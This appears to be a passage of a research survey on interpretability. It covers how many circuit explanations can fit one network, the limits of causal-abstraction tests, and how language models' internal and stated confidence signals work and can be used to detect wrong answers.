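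### Several explanations for one behaviour

More data does not help when several explanations fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. We test a proposed circuit by setting everything outside it to 0. The circuit reproduces the behaviour perfectly whether it contains A, B or both. Preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between A and B.

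We can tell these circuits apart with a different intervention. If we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Here we knew which interventions would separate the candidates, but in a large model, finding them is much of the problem. Such redundancy does occur in language models, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small show.

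In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations for networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits inside it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be assigned logic gates in 535.8 ways consistent with their activations. The researchers also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

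As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, but it levelled off after four gates.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so an explanation has few inputs on which it could fail. A language task offers thousands of prompts for testing an explanation, but a language model also has far more components that could form a circuit. Méloux and colleagues tested one somewhat larger case, a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

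They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. If the aim is to predict or control behaviour, any explanation that makes this possible may be good enough, depending on the use. Someone who wants to disable a harmful behaviour in the network with A and B, for example, needs to know about both, because removing only A would achieve nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, not just the one the method returned.

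### When the mapping does the work

Causal abstraction is the most developed account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a common language for the field and warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. For the task with two names, an algorithm might have one intermediate variable, which records whether the name that appears again was the first or the second. The test goes as follows:

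1. Choose an invertible function φ that turns the activations at some layer into new coordinates, and assign some of the coordinates to the variable.
2. Run the model on one sentence, replace those coordinates with their values from another sentence, convert back to activations, and let the later layers run.
3. Make the same exchange in the algorithm, giving its variable the value from the other sentence.
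4. Check whether the model and the algorithm give the same answer.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of exchanges on which the algorithm and the network agree. Researchers usually restrict φ to rotations and train it to maximize this accuracy. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that the test is uninformative without it, because if φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task.

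The proof needs further assumptions, which the researchers consider reasonable in practice. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must give different activations at every layer, and for every output, each layer must have a setting that produces it. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Under these assumptions, φ can behave roughly like a lookup table. It can identify the inputs from their distinct activations and make the exchange produce whatever answer the algorithm requires.

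The theorem does not guarantee that such a function can be learned from limited data, but the experiments suggest that it often can. With a flexible φ, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on the task with two names in Pythia models whose weights were still random. The theorem does not cover these models, because they cannot do the task. With rotations, accuracy came close to perfect only for a fully trained model. The scores came from held-out examples, so testing on new cases did not reveal the problem, but running the same method on an untrained network did.

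The choice of φ also affects where a variable seems to be. A small network was trained to judge whether the vectors in two pairs were either equal in both pairs or unequal in both. When φ was a rotation, the results of the two comparisons seemed to be hard to manipulate by the time they reached the third layer. A more flexible φ found them equally well in every layer.

The obvious remedy is to limit how complex φ can be, but there is no agreed way to choose the limit. Rotations are a natural choice if models represent features as directions, but they will miss features with curved shapes. Researchers who studied probes had the same argument earlier about how complex a probe should be, and never settled it. Until someone does, it seems best to report accuracy at several levels of complexity, each next to the result for a random network.

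### Known answers, repeated runs and predictions fixed in advance

Researchers can test a method directly if they construct the test case so that they know the right answer. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) the right dictionary size and the right number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%.

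When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. BatchTopK, which differs only in choosing its active features across a batch of examples, recovered 3 of the 3,200. An SAE can evidently score well on reconstruction without finding the right features. A real model may not be built from such features at all, so success on artificial data shows that a method can work, not that it has worked in a particular case. In audits that come closer to real use, one team hides a fault in a large model and another tries to find it.

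A result can also depend on chance. To check for this, researchers can resample the prompts, retrain the dictionary or φ from other random starting points, and report how much the explanation changes. Resampling prompts takes little compute because it reuses stored activations. Changing the starting point can have a large effect. The two sets of autoencoders that Li compared often led to different choices of features for an attribution graph. But a result can be the same in every run and still have the faults described above, as the random networks with perfect scores show.

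Researchers can also record their predictions before they run an experiment. Psychologists adopted this practice, called pre-registration, after many of their findings failed to replicate, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions that interpretability could borrow it. For attribution graphs, Lindsey and colleagues already fix the labels and groups of features in advance, but not the range of layers. Also fixing the layers, the intervention strength and the expected answer would leave less room to pick the most favourable result. Pre-registration would make little sense for exploratory work, whose purpose is to find hypotheses worth testing.

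A prediction is most useful when rival explanations predict something else. Wang and colleagues made a correct prediction about repeated names, but they could have made it without knowing about the circuit. In the tests by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, predictions were no better with descriptions of activations than with the transcript alone.

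## Does a language model represent how sure it is?

The evidence so far suggests that language models have several internal signals related to how sure they are, and that these signals measure different things. The confidence a model states is only loosely related to whether its answer is right. Claims about a model's confidence are easier to check than most claims about its internals, because many of its answers are plainly right or wrong.

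### Three kinds of confidence, two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra". The probability the model gave to that token is one kind of confidence. If the user then asks how sure it is, the model may generate the text "95%", which is its stated confidence. Its activations may also contain a signal that differs between questions it tends to get right and questions it tends to get wrong, whether or not this signal affects what it writes.

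The three can easily differ. A model that is certain of a price may split its probability between "10 cents" and "$0.10", so neither looks very likely. Stated confidence depends on how the user asks for it. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the tone of a prompt can raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the model's token probabilities, and that the model doesn't report those probabilities even when asked to. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, internal probes and the agreement between repeated answers in 30 experimental settings, and concluded that they are not interchangeable. Agreement between answers was the most informative but took about ten times as much computation.

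There are also different things to be unsure about. Uncertainty is aleatoric when the question has no single answer, as with the result of a coin toss, and epistemic when the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give the standard way to separate them:

H[y | x] = average over θ of H[y | x, θ] + I[y; θ | x]

Here H is entropy, which measures how spread out the probability is over the possible answers y to a question x, and the average is over all settings θ of the weights that fit the training data. The first term on the right is the aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much the settings' predictions differ. Suppose there are only two such settings, equally plausible. For a coin toss, both give heads and tails a probability of 50% each, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit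 and all of it is aleatoric. For the question of which of two cities is a capital, one setting gives the first city 100% and the other gives the second city 100%. The average prediction is again 50/50 and the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

A single model that gave 50/50 in both cases would look equally unsure about each. Nobody can compute this split exactly for a large language model, because that would require a distribution over billions of weights. The split also depends on the information available, since a question that looks like a coin toss may become answerable with one more fact.

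### Scoring a confidence signal

A confidence score is calibrated if answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence and compute

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 55 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05. Each group holds half the answers, so the calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 0.125.

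AUROC instead measures how well the scores rank the answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model in the example gets only 0.58. If we changed its 90% scores to 70% and its 60% scores to 55%, the calibration error would fall to zero, but the AUROC would stay at 0.58 because the order would be the same.

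A signal can also rank answers perfectly but be badly calibrated. If a model gives 95% confidence to every right answer and 85% to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, but if half its answers are wrong, its calibration error is 0.45. A model that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, has no calibration error, but its confidence is useless for picking out mistakes. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalises both faults. For the model with 200 answers it is 0.25, the same as the model would get by giving every answer 50% confidence.

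### Recognising a name

One internal signal indicates whether the model has learned about the person or thing in a question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions that are active for entities the model recognises, and others that are active for entities it does not. Steering along these directions could make a chat model refuse questions about familiar entities, or invent facts about unfamiliar ones it would otherwise have refused to answer questions about. The steering also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts from the name to the final position. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their directions changed when the chat model refused, which suggests that chat training reused an existing mechanism.

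Lindsey and colleagues traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs. Features for declining to answer are on by default, and features for a familiar name switch them off. This mechanism fails when the model recognizes the name but doesn't know the fact it was asked for. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper by other people. The signal therefore indicates that the model has heard of the subject, which is only a rough guide to whether it knows the answer.

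If this account is right, a made-up answer needs no special internal state, because it is what the model produces when nothing stops it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) offers weak support for this. It broke a refusal direction into sparse autoencoder features and found features for apology, politeness and official-sounding language, but none that marked invented answers. Only one of the refusal features produced the opening word that carried the causal effect. The support is weak because a sparse autoencoder can miss features, including one that marks invented answers.

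### Neurons that adjust the next-token probabilities

Other components change how strongly the model favours its most likely next token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines a set of neurons in the last layer that have large output weights. Training penalises large weights, so their size suggests that these neurons matter. Yet the neurons write almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix shrinks almost to zero. In GPT-2 small, these directions make up about a dozen of the 768 dimensions.

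These "entropy neurons" act through the normalisation step just before the unembedding, which divides the residual vector by roughly its own length. If a neuron doubles the vector's length by adding to the ignored directions, normalisation halves the rest of the vector, which halves every logit. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, so the top token's probability falls from 87% to 67% but the ranking doesn't change.

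To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced neurons' activations with their averages, with and without holding the normalisation fixed. Holding it fixed made no significant difference to the effect of 100 random neurons, but it made a large difference for the six entropy neurons they selected. For some of those six, only a small fraction of the effect remained. Splitting a logit into the direct contributions of each layer misses these neurons because that method leaves normalisation out. They found such neurons in several model families, with up to 7 billion parameters. When a text repeats itself and induction heads make the model very sure of what comes next, entropy neurons lower its confidence, which limits the loss when a confident prediction is wrong.

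They also discovered token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from overall token frequencies, which a model relies on when it has little other information.

Both kinds of neuron regulate the model's confidence in its next token. Identifying them does not explain how a model arrives at a stated confidence such as "95%".

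### How a model arrives at a stated confidence

A model might work out its confidence only when asked for it, or it might do so while answering and store the result. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mostly on trivia questions with Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer and a line break, followed by instructions to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and finally "Confidence:". The activations at the line break can depend on the answer but not on the request for a rating, because a token can draw only on the tokens before it. If the model computes its confidence only on request, changing those activations should have no particular effect on the rating.

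Steering at the line break changed the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. The researchers then replaced the answer's embeddings with averages, which pushed the rating to the bottom of the scale, and restored the original activations one at a time. Restoring the activation at the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the one at the next token recovered none.

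These effects could have come from the content of the answer, so the researchers also swapped activations between questions. Copying the activations at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating more than copying them from another high-confidence question did.

The researchers blocked attention between tokens to trace how information about the answer reaches the rating. With a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, stopping the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Stopping the colon from attending to the line break changed about 21%, and the effect peaked at layers 30 to 36. Stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, and the effect peaked earlier, at layers 22 to 28. The model appears to gather information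 from the answer, store it at the line break and retrieve it later. With the longer prompt, blocking the direct link had no effect, probably because more than a hundred tokens of instructions provided other routes.

This is good evidence that the model stores something about its confidence before it reads the request, but weaker evidence that this is the main mechanism, since restoring the line break recovered only a quarter of the confidence. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, averaging out the line break had no effect, apparently because the same information was spread through the written reasoning. The prompt also opens by introducing an answer the model gave earlier, which could hint that a judgement is coming. The researchers' claim that the computation is automatic may therefore be slightly too strong.

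Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model's stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question than token probabilities alone provide. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Intervening at the token just before the answer, where the model picks the answer's first word, had no effect on the stated confidence. However, stated confidence predicted correctness less well (AUROC 0.71) than the average probability of the answer's tokens did (0.75).

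### Being right, or being ready to commit

The extra information may concern whether the model will stand by its answer, rather than whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Then, in a separate step, each model chose whether to show its answer to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 AUROC on average. The same difference for token probabilities was only 0.015 in the four models that didn't reason in writing first.

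Such a gap can arise even if a model's confidence is a genuine but imperfect estimate of being right. If the model withholds every answer below some level of confidence, its confidence will predict its choices almost by definition. To check for this, Kumaran removed from stated confidence everything that token probability could predict. What remained still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This test works only if token probability captures nearly all the information about correctness in stated confidence. That seems plausible for the multiple-choice questions given to the non-reasoning models, but less so for reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of seven comparisons.

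The activations of Gemma 4 31B show a similar pattern. A probe applied just after the answer predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later withhold that answer, before the prompt had offered the choice. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two probes' directions were at right angles. Kumaran then steered the model along the part of the stated-confidence direction not shared with token probability, which changed how often it withheld its answers.

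Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, report a similar separation in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how often a model got each question right in 50 attempts, and found a direction that tracked this accuracy with a correlation of 0.80 in Qwen2.5-7B. The direction for stated confidence was nearly at right angles to it, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. On mathematics problems, steering along the confidence direction moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. When the model had to solve the problem and rate itself in the same response, the directions for confidence and accuracy became opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63.

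In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles, and readings along them can still be correlated, so the right angle is less striking than it sounds. The negative value is much less likely to occur by chance.

The two studies disagree about how much the model represents about its own accuracy. Miao and Ungar found a strong signal before the model had answered, and they argue that the model has the information it needs but fails to express it. Kumaran's probe for correctness scored 0.53 at the end of the question, which is almost chance. The results may differ because the studies used different questions and measures. Accuracy over 50 attempts depends heavily on the question's difficulty, which a probe may be able to detect from the question alone. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*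 found that a baseline using only the prompt largely matched the early probe signal for factual recall. Part of what looks like self-knowledge may therefore be information about how hard the question is for everyone.

### What inflates the number

Stated confidence is usually too high. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that caused this in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the prompt with the correct answer instead. They measured confidence as the average logit of high ratings minus that of low ratings, and kept the cases in which substituting the correct answer sharply lowered it. They then used gradient-based patching to find the connections responsible for the drop.

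The 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reproduced at least 70% of the effect, and keeping more connections raised this to over 85%. Removing those 3,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high ratings. In Qwen, the main components were MLP layers in the last third of the model, and in Llama they also included two attention heads near the middle. For each model, most of the top ten components were the same across three sets of questions.

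The researchers then changed only the top ten components while the model gave its rating, either replacing their outputs with averages from the altered prompts or steering them away from overconfidence. The table gives the calibration error on PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Averaged | Best steering |
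|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |

Some of these improvements are very large, but calibration error alone can mislead. When the researchers strengthened the steering in Llama on PopQA from 0.5 to 0.6, the calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.020, but the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers had not changed, so the ratings had presumably become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The best-calibrated setting may work partly by giving nearly everything a low rating. Platt scaling, an old method that adjusts the scores using answers already marked right or wrong, reached a calibration error of 0.008 on the same task without changing the model's internals. Zhao and colleagues don't claim to beat such methods, and present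 the improvement mainly as evidence that they found the right components.

As a control, Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's own answer with different kinds of text. For Qwen on PopQA, inserting the true answer lowered the confidence measure by 8.50, a plausible wrong answer lowered it by 7.71, and an unrelated phrase of similar length lowered it by 8.68. The circuit was evidently responding to the loss of the model's own answer, and the truth of the replacement made little difference. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is confident in its own answer, whether or not that answer is true.

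This conclusion may hold only for the selected cases, in which inserting the truth made the model less confident. In other cases, inserting the truth made it more confident, and the circuit for those cases shared none of its top ten components with the first circuit. The model may therefore have a separate mechanism that does respond to correct answers.

### Do these accounts fit together?

Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as a sophisticated self-evaluation, while Zhao and colleagues describe a bias that is largely blind to correctness. They differ partly because Zhao and colleagues examined only the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to write its rating, so the components they found could be reading and exaggerating something stored earlier. Nobody seems to have run both sets of experiments on the same model, and a model with 3 billion parameters may work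 differently from one with 27 billion. Kumaran's later results are closer to those of Zhao and colleagues on what the rating means, since readiness to stand by an answer is much the same as confidence in what one has said.

Another apparent conflict involves a 2025 study by Teplica and colleagues, which used probes to estimate whether a model will know an answer. As Kumaran and colleagues summarise it, the study found that the same components contribute to these estimates and to the accuracy of the answers. But when Zhao and colleagues compared circuits in Qwen, only three of the top ten components for stated confidence were also in the top ten for retrieving the answer. Both findings can be true if recalling a fact produces a signal of how reliable the recall was, and the model's stated confidence mostly doesn't depend on that signal.

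### Where the signals can be read

These mechanisms are at different depths. In Gemma 3 27B, confidence is stored a little over a third of the way through the layers and retrieved about halfway through. The components that inflate confidence in Qwen2.5-3B are mostly in the last third, and entropy neurons are in the final layer. Depth also depends on the task, since probes become informative in earlier layers for recall than for reasoning.

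Liang and colleagues compared four stages of the computation instead of individual layers. Components write to the residual stream, the stream determines the token probabilities, and these determine how likely each meaning is. Each step can only lose information, just as a sum of 4 doesn't reveal whether the parts were 3 and 1 or 2 and 2. In principle, then, reading further inside the model can never be worse. To find out how much it helps, they trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was right, adding features from one stage at a time. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the AUROCs were:

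| Features available | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| + token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| + residual stream | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| + separate component outputs | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

The gains are real but small, and they were mostly smaller still for the base version of Qwen and for Llama-3.1-8B. Separating the components made the result on PopQA slightly worse, since a classifier then has to find the useful information among many more numbers. Every row includes features from 20 sampled answers, so the table shows how much internal signals add to repeated sampling, but not how well they work without it. Their performance without sampling matters more to anyone who wants a warning that takes little compute. On the open-ended questions, the residual stream helped most with the model's confident errors,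 which token probabilities are most likely to miss.

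## Can internal signals warn that an answer is wrong?

Internal signals can warn of many wrong answers, and on long answers they do much better than token probabilities. But most detectors work best on questions like those in their training data, and they often miss the model's confident errors.

The main methods differ in what they read and how much they cost:

| Method | What it reads | Extra computation per answer | Needs answers marked right or wrong |
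|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of the answer's own tokens | Almost none | No |
| Stated confidence | A rating the model writes | A few more tokens | No |
| Semantic entropy | Meanings of about ten sampled answers | Five to ten times the cost of answering | No |
| Correctness probe | Activations from one answer | Almost none | Yes, for training |
| Semantic entropy probe | Activations from one answer | Almost none | No, but needs sampled answers for training |

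Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers disagree in meaning. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, describe the standard procedure. The model answers the same question ten times with some randomness. A second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The score is then

semantic entropy = −Σ (share of answers in group) × log(share)

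If all ten answers agree, the score is 0. If seven answers fall in one group, two in another and one in a third, it is 0.80 (using natural logarithms), and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a better statistical estimate to get the same performance from 41% fewer samples on average, but the method still needs several answers per question.

### Training a probe

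To train a correctness probe, researchers have a model answer many questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and save the activation h at one layer and token, often the last token of the answer. They then fit

probability of error = σ(w · h + b)

where w and b are learned, and σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. Using the probe afterwards takes one dot product per answer.

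Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. They computed the semantic entropy of each training question from ten samples, labelled it high or low, and trained a probe to predict that label from the activation of a single answer. This method needs sampling only during training, and nobody has to know the right answers. On datasets like those in training, these probes detected errors about as well as correctness probes. On datasets left out of training, they beat correctness probes by 0.02 to 0.11 AUROC, depending on the model, but did worse than actual sampling. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from activations than truth is, because uncertainty is a property of the model itself.

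They also checked that the probe responds to uncertainty. When they gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained on prompts with such passages. However, one of their datasets contained many yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings, so a probe could score well on it by recognising the type of question, without detecting uncertainty.

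### Checking long answers word by word

A single score is of little use for a long answer that mixes true and false claims. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to score every token instead. They asked models for detailed answers, then had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for each name, date and citation and label it as supported or not. These labels contain errors. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When they planted false details in Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 81% of the false details and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

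An item such as "born in 2002" may be wrong only in its last digits. The researchers therefore scored each item by its highest-scoring token, and training gradually shifted from judging every token to judging this maximum. They also trained a version with adapters, small trainable additions to the model's layers. The AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B were:

| Method | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
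|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

These results are encouraging because the training data did not include the medical or mathematics sets. The advantage is smaller on short answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy scored 0.94 on trivia and the linear probe scored 0.92. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of annotated data and reports that a small nonlinear network beat a linear probe.

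The best detector in the table caught 72% of false items in long factual answers when it wrongly flagged 10% of true ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried making the model stop and reply "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed a threshold. Without this rule, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of a set of hard factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Reducing the errors substantially meant losing about half of the correct answers, and the researchers consider the method unready for practical use. It also isn't designed for errors in which every name is real but the claimed relationship between them is false. (The next section discusses training a model against such a detector.)

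### Steering until the answer changes

Probes look for a pattern that goes with errors. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, instead measured how hard they had to push on a model's activations to change its answer:

1. Record the model's normal answer to a question.
2. At the last token of the prompt, apply the J-lens to each of the last ten layers and note the top word. The word that comes top in the most layers is the consensus word.
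3. Steer along the J-lens vector v for that word in all ten layers, using new h = h + α (‖h‖ / ‖v‖) v. The factor in brackets makes α a fraction of the activation's own length.
4. Raise the strength of α from 0.01 to 0.50 in steps of 0.01, both towards the word and away from it, until the meaning of the answer changes.
5. Take the smallest strength that changed the answer as the causal robustness margin. A small margin counts as high uncertainty.

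Suppose one answer changes at α = 0.03 and another only at 0.20. The method treats the first as much less certain, even if the model gave both the same probability.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on five sets of questions. Right answers had larger margins on average in every case. On TriviaQA, Llama's average margin was 0.151 for right answers and 0.047 for wrong ones. The AUROC for detecting errors ranged from 0.56 to 0.75:

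| Questions | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| PopQA (facts of varying popularity) | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

These scores are modest. Token entropy, which takes almost no extra compute, scored higher than the margin in 11 of the 15 combinations, including all nine on TriviaQA, PopQA and MedQA. The margin is more useful when combined with another signal. Adding it to agreement among ten sampled answers raised the score in all 15 combinations, for example from 0.65 to 0.75 for Gemma on TriviaQA. Adding it to token entropy helped in 11 combinations but made the results on MedQA worse for all three models. Measuring the margin of a very stable answer can take up to 100 reruns, 50 in each direction,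 which is far more than semantic entropy needs.

Komanduri and colleagues also tested whether learning a fact increases the margin. They trained models on Wikipedia material about selected people and things, which raised Llama's accuracy on questions about them from 11% to 55%. Llama's average margin rose from 0.040 to 0.072 for answers that changed from wrong to right and fell slightly for answers that stayed wrong, as one would expect if the margin reflects knowledge. But Qwen's margins rose almost as much for subjects it had not been trained on (by 0.016) as for those it had (by 0.018), so some of Qwen's increase seems to be a general effect of training.

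### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

A model can also be unsure because the examples in its prompt contradict each other. In-context learning means inferring a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, such as news headlines labelled by category, without any change to the model's weights. The model's uncertainty is aleatoric if some of the labels are wrong, and epistemic if the labels are clear but the model can't work out the task.

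Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, separate the two with a variant of function vectors. A function vector is a sum of the outputs of certain attention heads, and adding it to the activations can make a model perform a task even when the prompt contains no examples. Their method has four steps:

1. Shuffle the labels in some example prompts, so that the model does worse. Replace one head's output at a time with its average from correctly labelled prompts, and keep the 20 heads that do most to restore the right answer.
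2. On a new prompt, add up the outputs of those heads at the final token. This sum is the self-function vector, which represents the task as the model has understood it from this prompt.
3. Add the vector to the residual stream at the final token, about a third of the way through the layers, and record the new prediction.
4. Treat the entropy of the new prediction as aleatoric uncertainty. Subtract it from the entropy of the original prediction to get the epistemic part.

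Suppose the original prediction is split 50/50 between two labels (1 bit of entropy), and adding the vector changes it to 90/10 (0.47 bits). The method then attributes 0.47 bits of the original uncertainty to the data and the other 0.53 to the model. Reinforcing the model's representation of the task is meant to remove uncertainty about what the task is, leaving only the uncertainty that comes from the data.

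This is a rough version of the formula in the previous section. The exact formula averages over many possible tasks, so its epistemic part is never negative. With a single vector, the epistemic part could be negative, because adding the vector could make the new prediction more spread out than the original. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the link to the theory is indirect, and that the layer and number of heads need tuning for each model.

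To test whether the method separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, they flipped a growing share of the labels in multiple-choice vocabulary questions, which should raise aleatoric uncertainty. In Llama-2-70B, the rank correlation between the share flipped and the aleatoric estimate was 0.80, compared with 0.73 for ordinary entropy. In Llama-2-7B, both correlations were below 0.2. They then rephrased the questions and inserted odd characters, which should raise only epistemic uncertainty and leave the aleatoric estimate unchanged. In Llama-2-70B, the estimate's correlation with the distortion was 0.03, compared with 0.08 for ordinary entropy. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.30, so the method hardly separated the two kinds of uncertainty in that model.

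The researchers also used the aleatoric estimate to detect wrong answers. For Llama-2-7B the AUROCs were:

| Method | Vocabulary | Everyday reasoning | School mathematics | News topics | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary entropy | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Earlier decomposition method | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
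| Average function vector | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Self-function vector | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

The gain is large only for mathematics, and most of it comes from using a function vector at all rather than from computing one for each prompt.

### When is a probe mechanistic?

A correctness probe is only a classifier unless an intervention shows that the model uses the information the probe detects. Steering along the directions for familiar and unfamiliar names changes whether a model answers or declines, so the model does use those directions. The two methods above also intervene on the model, and steering can show that an answer is fragile, but the finding that fragile answers are wrong more often is still a correlation.

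A plain classifier can still be good at detecting wrong answers. Knowing the mechanism mainly helps to predict where the classifier will fail. Without that knowledge, researchers should at least check whether activations add anything to simpler information. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) did this for computer security tasks in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. Models had to produce the catalogue numbers of known attack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong if the number did not exist. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on the activations alone scored 0.915. A classifier that combined the prompt, the answer's text and format, token probabilities and agreement between samples scored 0.971, and adding the activations raised this only to 0.975.

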